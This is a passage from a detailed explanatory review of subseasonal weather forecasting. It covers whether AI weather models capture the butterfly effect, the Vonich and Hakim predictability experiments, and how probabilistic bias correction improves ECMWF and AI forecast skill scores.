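The AI weather models that appeared in the 2020s produced a very different result. Selz and Craig, in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023), tested one of them, Pangu-Weather, and found no rapid early error growth. Its errors grew slowly however small they were, as if β were zero. Taken at face value, this meant that forecasts could extend arbitrarily far ahead, given good enough data. LMU Munich, where Craig works, concluded that the model would significantly overestimate the atmosphere's predictability.

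In 2026, Selz and Craig repeated the test on six AI models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, comparing them with ICON, a physics-based model. The simulations started from differences equal to 0.1% of today's uncertainty. In the finest-resolution version of ICON, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly near rain. None of the AI models reproduced this pattern.

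They also ran each model for 45 days from ten sizes of starting error, except the finest version of ICON, which needed too much computing power. They measured the horizon as the time the differences between runs took to reach a quarter of their saturated energy. In the coarser ICON runs, the horizon levelled off at 12–13 days as the starting error shrank. Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora showed no limit. Google DeepMind's GraphCast showed a limit of about 15 days on a graphics processor and 17 on an ordinary processor, but Selz and Craig traced it to numerical noise, which came from the computer's limited precision and was unrelated to storms. In another model, NeuralGCM, the apparent limit disappeared on an ordinary processor.

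The problem remains in newer probabilistic models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) tested four of them and found that errors spread to larger scales as expected, but the models poorly reproduced the fast initial growth of very small errors.

Selz and Craig suspect that the training data are the cause. AI models are trained on analyses, which are estimates of past weather that combine observations with a physical model. They estimate that the errors in these analyses are about 1,000 times as large as the differences in the test, so the models had no examples of how such tiny differences develop.

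Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*: the data are too coarse in space and time. They trained AI models on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables, representing large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, representing small-scale processes. Models trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast well and showed no butterfly effect. When models were trained on all the variables at short intervals, errors grew rapidly and the forecasts became about seven times worse.

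Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. It consists of four networks, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Forecasts from the 24-hour network stayed useful for 9.3 days, and small errors grew slowly. In the 1-hour network, small errors grew much as in a physical model, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that loss may come from taking 24 times as many imperfect steps. The 1-hour network also generates more small-scale variation than its training data contain, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues avoid calling the growth a real butterfly effect.

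In the most surprising test, a network trained to work out yesterday's weather from today's gave useful results for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forward version. Physical equations fail almost at once when run backwards, because friction and other damping turn into explosive growth. The networks seem to have learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one. They capture the average effect of small processes on large ones without the errors those processes cause. This probably helps them forecast, but it makes them poorly suited to measuring how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

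### Skill to day 30, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used one of these AI models, a version of GraphCast with a one-degree grid (about 110 km at the equator), to test whether a better starting state could have produced a good forecast of past weather.

The researchers ran a forecast starting from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and compared it with the weather that followed at six-hour intervals. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could trace the errors back through each step and calculate how to change every starting temperature, wind and humidity value to reduce them. They made a small adjustment, ran the forecast again and repeated the process up to 100 times. They first did this over two days of weather, then extended the period by three days at a time.

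They did this for two starting times on every day of 2020, fitting the first 14 days of each forecast. The mean squared error at day ten fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days. In those forecasts, the correlation with the real large-scale pressure pattern stayed above 0.6, a common threshold for a useful forecast, until day 27.5 and remained statistically significant until day 33.

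This experiment bears on Lorenz's limit more directly than bias correction does, because Vonich and Hakim changed only the model's starting state and scored weather maps for particular times instead of the odds of a warm or wet week. GraphCast's coarseness also helps their argument, because the model can't represent thunderstorms. If errors in such small features inevitably ruin the large-scale forecast within two weeks, no starting state should give GraphCast a good forecast for day 25. Vonich and Hakim found one every time they tried, and they suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly.

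However, the inference has a gap. Because the procedure uses the weather that followed, it can adjust the large-scale starting conditions to compensate for the later effects of the missing thunderstorms in that particular case. The adjusted start would fit that weather even if thunderstorms matter a great deal, and no forecaster could have chosen it in advance.

Vonich and Hakim also define the limit differently from Lorenz, as the lead time beyond which changing the starting state no longer reduces the error. By their definition, a single successful starting state is enough to extend the limit, whereas Lorenz was concerned with what a forecaster can predict from imperfect observations.

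In a twin experiment with GraphCast, Vonich and Hakim found that differences doubled about once a day from day 3 until they saturated. At that rate, a difference that had not saturated by day 30 would have grown by a factor of about 130 million since day 3. The starting state for an accurate month-long forecast must therefore be specified extremely precisely, which helps explain why the longer fits needed more precise arithmetic. No foreseeable observing network could measure the atmosphere that well, and Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have no way to find such states in real time.

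A more damaging objection is that the adjustments may correct GraphCast's own faults instead of errors in the starting data. Vonich and Hakim tested this by running Pangu-Weather from the adjusted states. At day four, the error fell by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather. Some of the difference may come from the transfer, since Pangu-Weather accepts only one of GraphCast's two starting maps and uses a finer grid. Vonich and Hakim still conclude that the adjustments mix real improvements with corrections specific to GraphCast.

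They also considered whether they had found the weather equivalent of an adversarial example, a tiny change to a picture that makes a neural network misidentify it. They argue against this because their procedure reduces errors instead of increasing them, and because even ten times as many rounds brought little further improvement. The average adjustment also makes physical sense, since it strengthens the Hadley circulation, the overturning of air between the equator and the subtropics, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5. But adding it to the starting conditions of every forecast reduced the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to each date, which are much harder to interpret.

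Vonich and Hakim weakened their own case in November 2026 with *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting state, and it used only about 180,000 adjustable numbers instead of 10.8 million. A large improvement from adjusting the starting state is therefore poor evidence that errors in that state caused the forecast error.

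They then tested changes to the starting state with Pangu-Weather as well, accepting a change only if it improved both models' forecasts. For pressure patterns over the first ten days, the improvement from changing the starting state alone fell from 79% to 31% for GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% for Pangu-Weather. The remaining improvement is more likely to reflect a real correction, although the two models learned from the same reanalysis and may share some of its errors.

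Vonich and Hakim now say the work "raises uncertainty" about whether their 30-day result shows a longer limit, and they ask where the line falls between meaningful correction and overfitting. Selz and Craig, who cite the original paper as an alternative view, trust physics-based models more on this question, and for now they seem right. A much stronger test would be to start a storm-resolving physical model from the adjusted states. If that model also made good forecasts beyond two weeks, GraphCast's quirks would be unlikely to explain them.

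### How much skill weeks three and four could hold

Most of these horizons apply to weather maps at a single moment. Probability forecasts can stay useful for longer. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 estimate by Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher of ECMWF that ensemble forecasts have a horizon of about 23 days. Zhang and colleagues, including Buizza, agree that some large, slow features remain predictable beyond two weeks, but they did not try to estimate the ultimate limit for probability forecasts.

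*Limits, Variability, and General Behavior of Statistical Predictability of the Midlatitude Atmosphere* gives a longer estimate from model ensembles. An ensemble started from a particular state of the atmosphere took about 45 days to become essentially the same as climatology, or about 40 days in the northern winter storm tracks, where many of the strongest storms travel. Both of PBC's scoring periods end well before then. The gap between 23 and 45 days suggests that real forecasts lose useful information early, though the two studies measure different things.

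A horizon shows when all skill is gone, but not how much remains in week three. To estimate the remaining skill, researchers can treat one member of an ensemble as the real weather, use the others to forecast it, and average the scores over many cases. This gives the skill the model would have if it were perfect. The horizons above don't provide this figure for weekly temperature, rainfall or pressure, so they can't show how close PBC comes to the best attainable score.

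They can still be compared with the size of its scores. The table gives the RPSS of an ideal forecast when a known share of the variation between weeks is predictable. It assumes normally distributed weather and the same predictable share everywhere.

| Predictable share of variation | Correlation | RPSS of an ideal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 11% | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
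| 33% | 0.57 | 0.20 |

An RPSS of 0.03, the average for ECMWF's AI model before PBC, requires only 5% of the variation to be predictable. In a twin experiment, the differences between the two runs would then be at 95% of their final size and look almost saturated. A score this small could therefore come from the slight remaining influence of the starting state, even after most researchers would say the limit had passed.

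The highest global scores in the PBC paper are about 0.2, which would require about a third of the variation to be predictable. Weekly averaging and slow influences such as the ocean are more likely sources of that much skill. Twin experiments can miss the ocean's contribution because both runs usually have the same sea temperatures. Both runs may give a wetter month than usual even if they differ completely on which days are wet.

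Real forecasts can fall far short of the ideal even when the model captures the predictable signal. In the earlier example, weekly temperatures vary by about 3 °C overall, including a slow signal of about 1 °C, and an ideal forecast scores about 0.06. If the model is also 1 °C too warm every week, its score drops to roughly zero and it appears to have no skill. Removing that bias would restore the score to 0.06 without better starting data or any change to Lorenz's limit.

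## How probabilistic bias correction works

PBC corrects a model's probabilities much as a forecaster would subtract 1 °C from a temperature forecast that always comes out 1 °C too warm. It makes separate corrections for each place, time of year and quintile. In *Enhancing AI and Dynamical Subseasonal Forecasts with Probabilistic Bias Correction*, the preprint of the *Nature* article, Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) describe its two components as machine learning models, though neither is a neural network. Debias++ averages past errors, and Persistence++ fits a linear regression. PBC then averages their results.

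The method needs a model's forecast for the target week, the same model's forecasts for past dates, observations of the same weather variable, and the date. The observations come from ERA5, on a global grid with cells 1.5 degrees wide, or about 167 km at the equator. Guan and colleagues applied PBC to ECMWF's dynamical ensemble, to ECMWF's AI model AIFS-SUBS, and to PoET, which uses neural networks to correct the dynamical ensemble before PBC receives it.

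### Turning the ensemble into probabilities

For each grid cell, PBC first counts how many ensemble runs fall below each quintile boundary in the target week. If ten of ECMWF's 101 runs fall below the lowest boundary, the forecast gives the coldest fifth a chance of about 10%. The next count gives the probability for the lowest two fifths combined, and so on up to all five, which total 100%. These cumulative probabilities are F₁ to F₅ in the RPS formula.

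After this step, the corrections use only these probabilities. Two runs that put the week in the coldest fifth count the same, even if one brings cold air from Siberia and the other from Greenland.

The quintile boundaries can come from observations or from the model's own hindcasts. Using the hindcasts is called operational debiasing. To reproduce ECMWF's version, Guan and colleagues took nine hindcast dates around each target date, in each of 20 years, with 11 runs each. That gives 1,980 values per grid cell, which they divided into five equal groups. If the model is 1 °C too warm, its boundaries are also 1 °C too warm, and the error cancels. ECMWF's *Creation of SUBS-M-Climate* says this builds in "some calibration for model bias and drift".

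Operational debiasing compares a model's forecasts only with the model's own climate. It assumes that a forecast in the coldest fifth of that climate indicates a week in the coldest fifth of the real climate. If the weeks the model forecasts as cold are seldom cold, adjusting the boundaries between fifths will not reveal the problem. PBC also checks the model's past probabilities against what happened.

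### Debias++: subtracting the usual error

Debias++ works on one grid cell and one quintile boundary at a time. It takes past dates near the same time of year, over 20 years, and compares the average probability the model gave with how often the event occurred. It then removes the difference from the new forecast:

corrected chance = new chance − (average past chance − observed frequency)

Suppose the model gives the coldest fifth a 10% chance at some location. On similar dates in past years, it gave an average of 12%, but such weeks occurred 20% of the time. Debias++ therefore gives

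10 − (12 − 20) = 18%

The model usually puts the chance of a very cold week at 12%, but such weeks occur 20% of the time. Its new forecast of 10% is only two points below its usual figure, so the corrected forecast is 18%, two points below the observed frequency. Without the correction, the forecast would imply half the normal risk.

A plain average may seem crude, but it suits the score. The RPS adds up squared differences between the forecast probability F and the outcome O, which is 1 or 0. If a forecaster must subtract the same number c from every past forecast, the total of

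(F − c − O)²

is smallest when c is the average of F − O. No other constant correction would have done better on those dates.

Choosing the dates is harder. ECMWF's *SEAS5 user guide* (2017), written for its seasonal forecasts, warns that bias can vary with the season, the region and how far ahead the forecast looks. That favours a narrow window around the target date. But one date a year for 20 years gives only 20 outcomes. If the true chance of an event is 20%, the frequency in such a small sample will typically be wrong by

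√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.09

or nine percentage points. That is larger than the eight-point correction in the example. A wider window containing the equivalent of 80 independent weeks would halve the error to about 4.5 points, at the risk of mixing January's bias with March's. Debias++ chooses the width that would have worked best over the previous three years.

The team's archive of real ECMWF forecasts begins in 2015, so forecasts for earlier years have to come from hindcasts. According to its guide, ECMWF makes hindcasts with a version of the system as close as possible to the one in current use. If the hindcasts came from an older version, Debias++ might correct faults that an upgrade had already removed.

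The observed frequency also may not be exactly 20%. The quintile boundaries for each date come from the 20 years before it, so in a warming region the coldest fifth should occur less than 20% of the time. Debias++ can learn some of this shortfall along with the model's bias. It could then beat climatology slightly even if the model contained no useful information about the week being forecast.

### Persistence++: deciding how far to trust the model

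A constant correction cannot fix a model whose forecasts swing too far. Suppose that whenever a model raises the chance of a cold week ten points above its usual figure, cold weeks become only four points more likely. The signal is real, but the model's response to it is too large. Debias++ would correct the model's usual figure but leave the ten-point rise unchanged.

Persistence++ can reduce the rise. It is a regression, which finds the weights that would have made a combination of inputs fit past outcomes most closely. In outline, the combination at each grid cell is

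forecast = a × model + b × climatology + c × recent week + d × earlier week

In the example, the best weight on the model would be about 0.4, which reduces a ten-point rise to four points. Where the model has shown no skill, its weight should be close to zero and the forecast should fall back towards climatology. If a model is too cautious, the weight can exceed 1.

The other two inputs are weeks of observed weather in the same grid cell. They help where conditions change slowly. For instance, after a hot, dry month, dry soil may keep a region warmer than normal for several more weeks. Persistence++ has no measurements of the soil, but recent temperatures may reflect its effect.

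The observations must predate the forecast, which limits their value. For a forecast of days 19–25, the most recent complete week of observations began nearly four weeks before the target week. A passing storm that long ago is almost no help in predicting the target week, but a drought may help a good deal.

Guan and colleagues usually run Persistence++ on probabilities calculated with the model's own quintile boundaries, so it starts from a forecast that operational debiasing has already corrected. The exceptions are PoET and the dynamical model's precipitation forecasts.

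### Making the probabilities valid and averaging them

Correcting the probability at each boundary separately can produce impossible results. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of the lowest fifth and a 32% chance of the lowest two fifths, and these forecasts are usually 5 and 15 points too high. The corrected figures are 25% and 17%, which would give the second fifth a chance of minus 8%.

PBC repairs this with isotonic regression, which finds the closest set of numbers that never decreases from one boundary to the next. Here, it replaces 25% and 17% with their average, 21%, so the lowest fifth has a 21% chance and the second fifth has none. PBC also keeps every figure between 0 and 100%. It applies these steps to Debias++ and Persistence++ separately, then takes the simple average of the two.

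The table completes the earlier example. All the numbers are invented, and the Persistence++ column shows only a plausible result, because calculating it would require the fitted weights.

| Chance that the week falls in | New model forecast | Average past forecast | Observed frequency | Debias++ | Persistence++ (invented) | PBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest fifth | 10% | 12% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
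| Coldest two fifths | 24% | 28% | 40% | 36% | 32% | 34% |
| Coldest three fifths | 42% | 48% | 60% | 54% | 52% | 53% |
| Coldest four fifths | 66% | 70% | 80% | 76% | 76% | 76% |

The original forecast gives the warmest fifth a 34% chance, since 66% lies below it. PBC reduces this to 24% because the model gives the warmest fifth 30% on an average date. This changes the forecast from a strong warning of heat to a slight tilt towards warmth.

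Averaging has a guaranteed benefit under this scoring rule. If the two components give probabilities p and q, and the outcome is O, then

((p + q)/2 − O)² = ½(p − O)² + ½(q − O)² − ¼(p − q)²

The averaged forecast's penalty is therefore never larger than the mean of the two components' penalties, and it is smaller whenever the components disagree. The average can still do worse than the better component, but nobody knows in advance which component will be better for a particular place and week. In the paper's tests, each component improved the raw dynamical forecasts by itself.

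The team retrains PBC every day, using only data that would have been available when the forecast was issued. A forecast issued today for days 19–25 cannot be scored until that week is over, so the newest forecast in the training data is always several weeks old. If the training data included later weeks, tests on past years would overstate how well the method performs in real use.

### From single values to probabilities

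PBC developed from adaptive bias correction (ABC), which five of PBC's thirteen authors helped create. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues) described ABC in a 2022 preprint and appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2023. ABC predicts a single temperature or rainfall total for two-week periods at 376 grid points in the contiguous United States. It averages three components. Dynamical++ subtracts the model's typical error, Climatology++ uses only past weather from the same time of year, and Persistence++ is an earlier version of PBC's regression. For weeks 3–4, the inputs to Persistence++ include observations from two fortnights, which begin 30 and 45 days before the target period.

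ABC could produce probabilities only indirectly, by calculating a correction for the ensemble average and moving every run by that amount. This shifts the centre of the forecast but leaves the runs as far apart as before. Suppose a model has the right average temperature but its runs are too close together, so that it gives the coldest and warmest fifths a 10% chance each when each occurs 20% of the time. The average has no error to correct, and moving all the runs would only make the forecast worse at one end.

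Debias++ can correct this because it has a separate correction for each boundary. It adds ten points to the chance of the coldest fifth and subtracts ten points from the chance of the coldest four fifths, which raises the chance of the warmest fifth to 20%. This widens the forecast without shifting its center. Mouatadid and colleagues wrote in the earlier ABC paper that a method should ideally optimize a probability score directly, and PBC does.

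### What the method leaves out

PBC has no equations for simulating winds or storms, and its inputs contain no index of the MJO, El Niño or the polar vortex. The ABC team used such indices only afterwards, to explain when their corrections helped. PBC also does not connect distant grid cells, so the correction for Chicago uses forecasts and observations for Chicago but none for the Indian Ocean.

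A large-scale pattern can therefore influence a PBC forecast in only two ways. The input model may simulate the pattern and its effects, which changes how many of the model's runs fall in each quintile. Or the pattern may already have affected recent local weather, which PBC uses through Persistence++. If a weak polar vortex is about to send cold air into Ohio and ECMWF's model misses the connection, PBC cannot add it.

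Some other correction methods combine information from across the map. Mouatadid and colleagues compared ABC with one of them, a neural network that corrects temperature and rainfall across the whole contiguous United States at once. PoET's networks also use data from more than one location at a time. When PBC corrects PoET's output, that output already reflects whatever the networks have learned, but PBC's own corrections remain local.

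Because Debias++ corrects only a model's average error, it can miss errors that depend on the weather pattern. Suppose a model overstates the chance of a wet week by ten percentage points when the MJO's storms are over the Indian Ocean, and understates it by ten points when they are over the Pacific. If both errors occur equally often, the average error is zero and Debias++ changes nothing. A method that included the state of the MJO could correct both errors, because they are systematic.

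Local averages and a handful of weights are less likely to overfit than a flexible network. Twenty years contain only a few strong El Niños, and a flexible network could easily fit patterns that are peculiar to those years and don't hold in general. The simpler method can also overfit when the sample is short.

PBC can also lag behind a changing climate, because it learns from the past. ABC had the same weakness. Mouatadid and colleagues suggested that some of the bias ABC failed to remove might reflect recent regional changes, such as less rain in the southeastern United States.

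### Why small starting errors still matter

Removing systematic error does not make a forecast less sensitive to its starting state. Suppose ECMWF runs its ensemble twice, from two sets of observations that differ by a tiny amount. By week three, the runs have diverged. One gives a 10% chance of temperatures in the coldest fifth, and the other gives 16%. Debias++ adds the same eight percentage points to both, because its correction depends on past forecasts and the time of year. The corrected chances are 18% and 24%, still six points apart.

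With a weight of 0.4 on the model, Persistence++ reduces the six-point difference to 2.4 points, and averaging with Debias++ leaves a difference of 4.2. But the correction also shrinks any real signal from the model in the same proportion. It makes the forecast less overconfident without helping to identify which ensemble started closer to the truth.

PBC is applied after the model runs have finished and does not change them. Their errors still double as quickly as before, and a storm that one run puts on the wrong coast stays there. In their 2026 conference abstract, Mouatadid and colleagues direct PBC at systematic bias, which they call "a primary bottleneck" for the models.

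The limits of the correction are clearest for a model that has lost all information about the target week. Its forecast would then be the same as its average past forecast for that time of year. In the worked example, the model would give the coldest fifth 12%, and Debias++ would return

12 − (12 − 20) = 20%

which is climatology, with an RPSS of zero. To score higher, PBC needs a model forecast that still differs from its usual one for good reason, recent local weather that still matters, or a trend that climatology has missed.

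## Tests on past years: how far the corrected forecasts beat climatology

Guan and colleagues measured how much PBC improves real forecasts by applying it to ECMWF's archived forecasts for 2016–2024 and comparing the results with the weather that followed. They scored forecasts for 939 target weeks across the globe.

The 939 target weeks cover only about 470 weeks of weather, because each began on a Monday or a Friday and neighbouring weeks therefore share three or four days. Guan and colleagues allow for this overlap by resampling blocks of dates when they test for significance.

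The number of years tested also matters. In *AIFS-SUBS: Extending Data-Driven Forecasting to Sub-Seasonal Timescales*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) explain that skill in this range depends on events such as MJO episodes and sudden breakdowns of the polar vortex, which happen only a few times a year. They say researchers typically use about twenty years, and that their own five is at the lower end. Nine years is therefore a reasonable test period, though not a long one.

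### Gains over the standard correction

The table gives the RPSS of ECMWF's dynamical model before PBC, and what PBC added. Each range covers weeks 3 and 4.

| | Temperature | Pressure | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | Below 0 | Below 0 | Slightly above 0 |
| After operational debiasing | 0.07–0.10 | 0.06–0.11 | Near 0 |
| PBC's gain over the debiased score | 26–37% | 16–32% | From near 0 to consistently positive |
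| Grid cells where PBC beat the debiased model | 91–92% | 89–91% | 98% |

The raw model scored below zero for temperature and pressure, but operational debiasing brings the scores up to 0.11 by changing only the quintile boundaries, so the same runs did contain useful signal. Most of the improvement on the raw model therefore comes from a correction that forecast centres already make.

The percentages also make PBC's gains look more uneven than they probably are. If the lower scores and the larger percentages both belong to week 4, as one would expect, PBC added about 0.026 to the temperature score and just under 0.02 to the pressure score in each week. The week 3 temperature score would then rise from 0.10 to about 0.13, which an ideal forecast could reach if roughly a fifth of the variation between weeks were predictable.

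The choice of baseline can greatly change a percentage gain. In their 2026 conference abstract, Mouatadid and colleagues reported gains of 70–80% for precipitation and over 200% for temperature and pressure, apparently relative to the raw model. Guan and colleagues reported raw scores below zero for temperature and pressure, and a percentage gain over a negative score has no clear meaning. The comparison with the debiased model is much more informative.

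The grid-cell figures show that the improvement didn't come from only a few regions. But a cell counts as improved however small its gain, and it can improve on the debiased model and still do worse than climatology. Neighbouring cells also share much of their weather, so the thousands of cells amount to far fewer independent tests.

Debias++ and Persistence++ each improved the raw forecasts for every variable and both weeks. Guan and colleagues attribute the consistent lead over operational debiasing to averaging the two methods' forecasts, which is plausible because averaging helps whenever the two disagree.

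### AI models and the two press statements

Guan and colleagues also tested PBC on forecasts from ECMWF's AI model, AIFS-SUBS, for 179 target weeks from 2025. The uncorrected model's average RPSS was 0.03, and PBC roughly doubled it. PBC tripled the scores for temperature in week 4 and precipitation in week 3, and doubled the score for pressure in week 4.

ECMWF trained this version of AIFS-SUBS on data up to 2024, apart from the five years it held back. PBC therefore learned most of the model's errors from years the model had trained on. AI models often do better on such years than on new ones, so PBC may have underestimated the errors it needed to correct in 2025. If so, the test was somewhat harder for PBC than it appears.

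A single year is still a weak basis for a general claim of doubling. Snell writes that one year is not enough to assess AIFS-SUBS fully, because the events that give it skill are so infrequent. The test on PoET, the neural-network system that corrects ECMWF's dynamical ensemble, also covers only one year, 2024. PoET had already improved ECMWF's scores for that year, and PBC raised them by a further 5–7% for temperature, 15–24% for pressure and 70–96% for precipitation. The small temperature gain suggests that PoET had already removed most of the temperature errors that PBC can correct.

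For 2017–2021, PBC-corrected forecasts from ECMWF's dynamical model scored higher than those from FuXi-S2S, an AI model that forecasts 42 days ahead, in 99–100% of grid cells for temperature, 97–99% for precipitation and 96–100% for pressure. FuXi-S2S received only the standard kind of correction, using boundaries from its own hindcasts, so the comparison does not establish which model would score higher if PBC corrected both.

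Winn writes that PBC doubled the accuracy of a "gold-standard forecasting model". In the paper, the gold standard is ECMWF's dynamical model, and PBC improved its debiased temperature and pressure scores by no more than 37%. Winn may have meant AIFS-SUBS, or may have drawn on *AI Weather Quest*, the MicroEnsemble team's page about its competition entry, where the team says MicroDuet doubles the skill of operationally debiased ECMWF forecasts. But MicroDuet also uses PoET, so that figure doesn't measure PBC's effect on a single model.

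Doubling a low skill score improves accuracy only slightly. When the RPSS rises from 0.03 to 0.06, the forecast's total penalty falls from 97% of climatology's to 94%, which reduces the error by about 3%.

An independent test adds to the evidence against Winn's other claim, that these forecasts were the first to beat climatology at this range. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) used ECMWF's debiased ensemble as the benchmark for a new AI model. Over 102 forecasts from December 2023 to November 2025, ECMWF's ensemble beat climatology for all three variables in each of weeks 3 to 6. By week 6, its scores had fallen to 0.031 for temperature, 0.041 for pressure and 0.005 for precipitation.

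### Extreme weeks and floods

For extreme weather, Guan and colleagues use the Brier skill score (BSS), which works like the RPSS but concerns a single yes-or-no event. If F is the forecast chance of the event and O is 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't,

BSS = 1 − (total of (F − O)² for the forecast ÷ total of (F − O)² for climatology)

An early version of the preprint counted any week in the lowest or highest fifth as extreme, which makes two weeks in five extreme. PBC improved the debiased model's week 4 scores by 44–54% for temperature, 35–95% for pressure and over 100% for precipitation.

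The revised version defines extremes more strictly, as the lowest or highest twentieth of values. PBC still beat the debiased model in 85% of grid cells for temperature, 90% for pressure and 96% for precipitation. This is better evidence about hazards, since a week in the warmest fifth may not be dangerous.

Scores for such rare events are usually small even when the forecasts are useful. Suppose extreme weeks occur 5% of the time, and a well-calibrated forecast puts the chance at 10% in a quarter of weeks and 3.3% in the rest. Its BSS is about 0.018. A 50% improvement in that score would add less than 0.01, so the percentages alone do not show how much better a warning has become.

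In the flood test, the team checked whether PBC gave higher odds of heavy rain before real disasters. They took floods from the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System, an international catalogue, and drew a box extending 10 degrees in every direction from the centre of each flood. They scored the rainfall forecasts for all land in the box over the week starting when the flood began.

The early version covered 2022–2024 and scored forecasts of the chance that rainfall would be in the highest fifth. The raw and debiased forecasts often did worse than climatology, while PBC beat it every year. The revised version uses the wettest twentieth and a much larger sample, with 2,435 floods in week 3 and 2,428 in week 4. At each lead time, only 88 floods had one of the two higher alert levels, which the team counts as severe. Until July 2023, the sample includes only floods that began on a Monday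 or a Friday, so recent floods are overrepresented.

Guan and colleagues conclude that PBC consistently improves early detection of high-impact events. But when a test selects weeks with floods, a forecast can score well by giving high odds of rain all the time. Suppose extreme rain occurs in 5% of cells in general but in 15% of the cells inside the flood boxes. A forecaster with no information who predicts a 10% chance everywhere, every week, gets the following scores.

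| Weeks scored | Share of cells with extreme rain | BSS of a constant 10% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 5% | −0.05 |
| Flood weeks only | 15% | +0.05 |

This probably doesn't explain PBC's result, because PBC learns from all weeks and Debias++ would lower the odds of extreme rain if they were usually too high. PBC also did well in the test on extreme precipitation, which includes weeks without extremes. That test is the better evidence, and the flood results mainly show that the improvement extends to weeks when a warning would have mattered.

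### How a warming trend earns skill

A forecast that beats climatology contains information that climatology lacks, but that information doesn't have to come from the atmosphere's starting state or the ocean. For temperature, some of it may reflect global warming.

The baseline's quintile boundaries come from 20 years of data that are, on average, about a decade old. If a region warms by 0.3 °C per decade, a given week will tend to be about 0.3 °C warmer than the baseline average, and a forecaster who knows only that can beat climatology. The size of the advantage depends on how much that week's temperature normally varies from year to year.

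| Normal variation (standard deviation) | True chance of the warmest fifth | RPSS from the trend alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 23% | 0.006 |
| 1.5 °C | 26% | 0.02 |
| 0.75 °C | 33% | 0.09 |

These temperatures are invented, but they show why the problem is greatest in the tropics, where temperatures vary little. The last row scores nearly the same as the debiased ECMWF model without using a weather forecast. The chances of extremes shift even more, and in that row the chance of a week in the warmest twentieth rises from 5% to about 11%.

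Wulff, Vitart and Domeisen (2022), in *Influence of trends on subseasonal temperature prediction skill*, showed the effect with artificial pairs of forecasts and outcomes. Skill scores rose as the trend explained more of the variation, even when the forecasts got the trend partly wrong. They also found the effect in ECMWF's subseasonal ensemble, where it was strongest in the tropics. They advise particular care with forecasts divided into categories such as quintiles, because the category boundaries and the baseline probabilities are both calculated as if the climate were unchanging.

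A moving 20-year baseline avoids most of the problem. In *Influence of Trends on Weeks 3-4 Temperature Prediction*, Cheng, Albers and colleagues compared US temperatures from 2011–2020 with a fixed 1981–2010 climatology and found that they tended to be warmer and that warm spells lasted longer. In *Influence of Trends on S2S Temperature Prediction*, Cheng calls this a "trend anomaly" and uses a moving 20-year climatology to reduce it. Guan and colleagues' baseline also moves forward each year, but it always lags the present climate by about a decade.

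Dong and Mengaldo's test gives a rough idea of how much this lag matters. Before scoring, they removed the linear trend from the temperature forecasts and observations, but not from those for pressure. Their weeks 3 and 4 run from day 15 to day 28, so the table uses values interpolated from their weekly scores to match Guan and colleagues' periods. The higher figure in each Guan range is assumed to belong to week 3.

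| Debiased ECMWF model | Days 19–25 | Days 26–32 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure, trend kept (Guan and colleagues) | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Pressure, trend kept (Dong and Mengaldo) | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Temperature, trend kept (Guan and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Temperature, trend removed (Dong and Mengaldo) | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The two tests' scores agree for pressure, where neither removed the trend, but differ by about 0.03 for temperature. Warming may therefore account for a third or more of the debiased model's temperature score. This is only an estimate, because the tests cover different years and Dong and Mengaldo use a version of the RPSS that adjusts for ensemble size. But the comparison also shows that ECMWF's model still has skill at predicting temperature after the trend is removed.

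It is harder to say how much of PBC's extra 0.026 comes from warming. The debiased model already benefits from the trend wherever it simulates the warming correctly, so PBC gains an advantage from the trend only where the model simulates it incorrectly. ECMWF's model underestimates warming in at least one region, the Eurasian Arctic. In *Multi-year trend errors in sub-seasonal reforecasts*, Tietsche, Vitart and colleagues (2022) found that hindcasts more than three weeks ahead showed only about 1 °C of warming per decade there, compared with about 2 °C in observations.

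Operational debiasing would leave today's forecasts there about 1 °C too cold. Debias++ can't fully correct this, because it subtracts an average error from the past 20 years and the error keeps growing. Persistence++ may do better, since its inputs include recent observed temperatures. Guan and colleagues could settle the question by removing the trend from the PBC forecasts and scoring them again.

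Skill from the warming trend is still useful to a farmer or a power company. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing long‐term trends into subseasonal temperature forecasts through trend‐aware postprocessing*, designed a correction specifically to add it. But this skill has no bearing on Lorenz's limit, because a forecaster could estimate the trend years in advance without looking at today's weather.

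### What the other variables, seasons and regions can settle

Warming can't easily explain the results for pressure and precipitation, whose long-term trends Dong and Mengaldo describe as relatively weak. But the precipitation scores have a different problem in places with many dry weeks.

Suppose half of all weeks at some location have no rain. The upper boundaries of the lowest two fifths are then both zero, and since rainfall can't be negative, no week can fall below them. Climatology nevertheless assigns chances of 20% and 40% to these impossible outcomes, which worsens its score every week. A forecast that corrects only this mistake would have an RPSS of 0.33 there, even with no skill at predicting rain.

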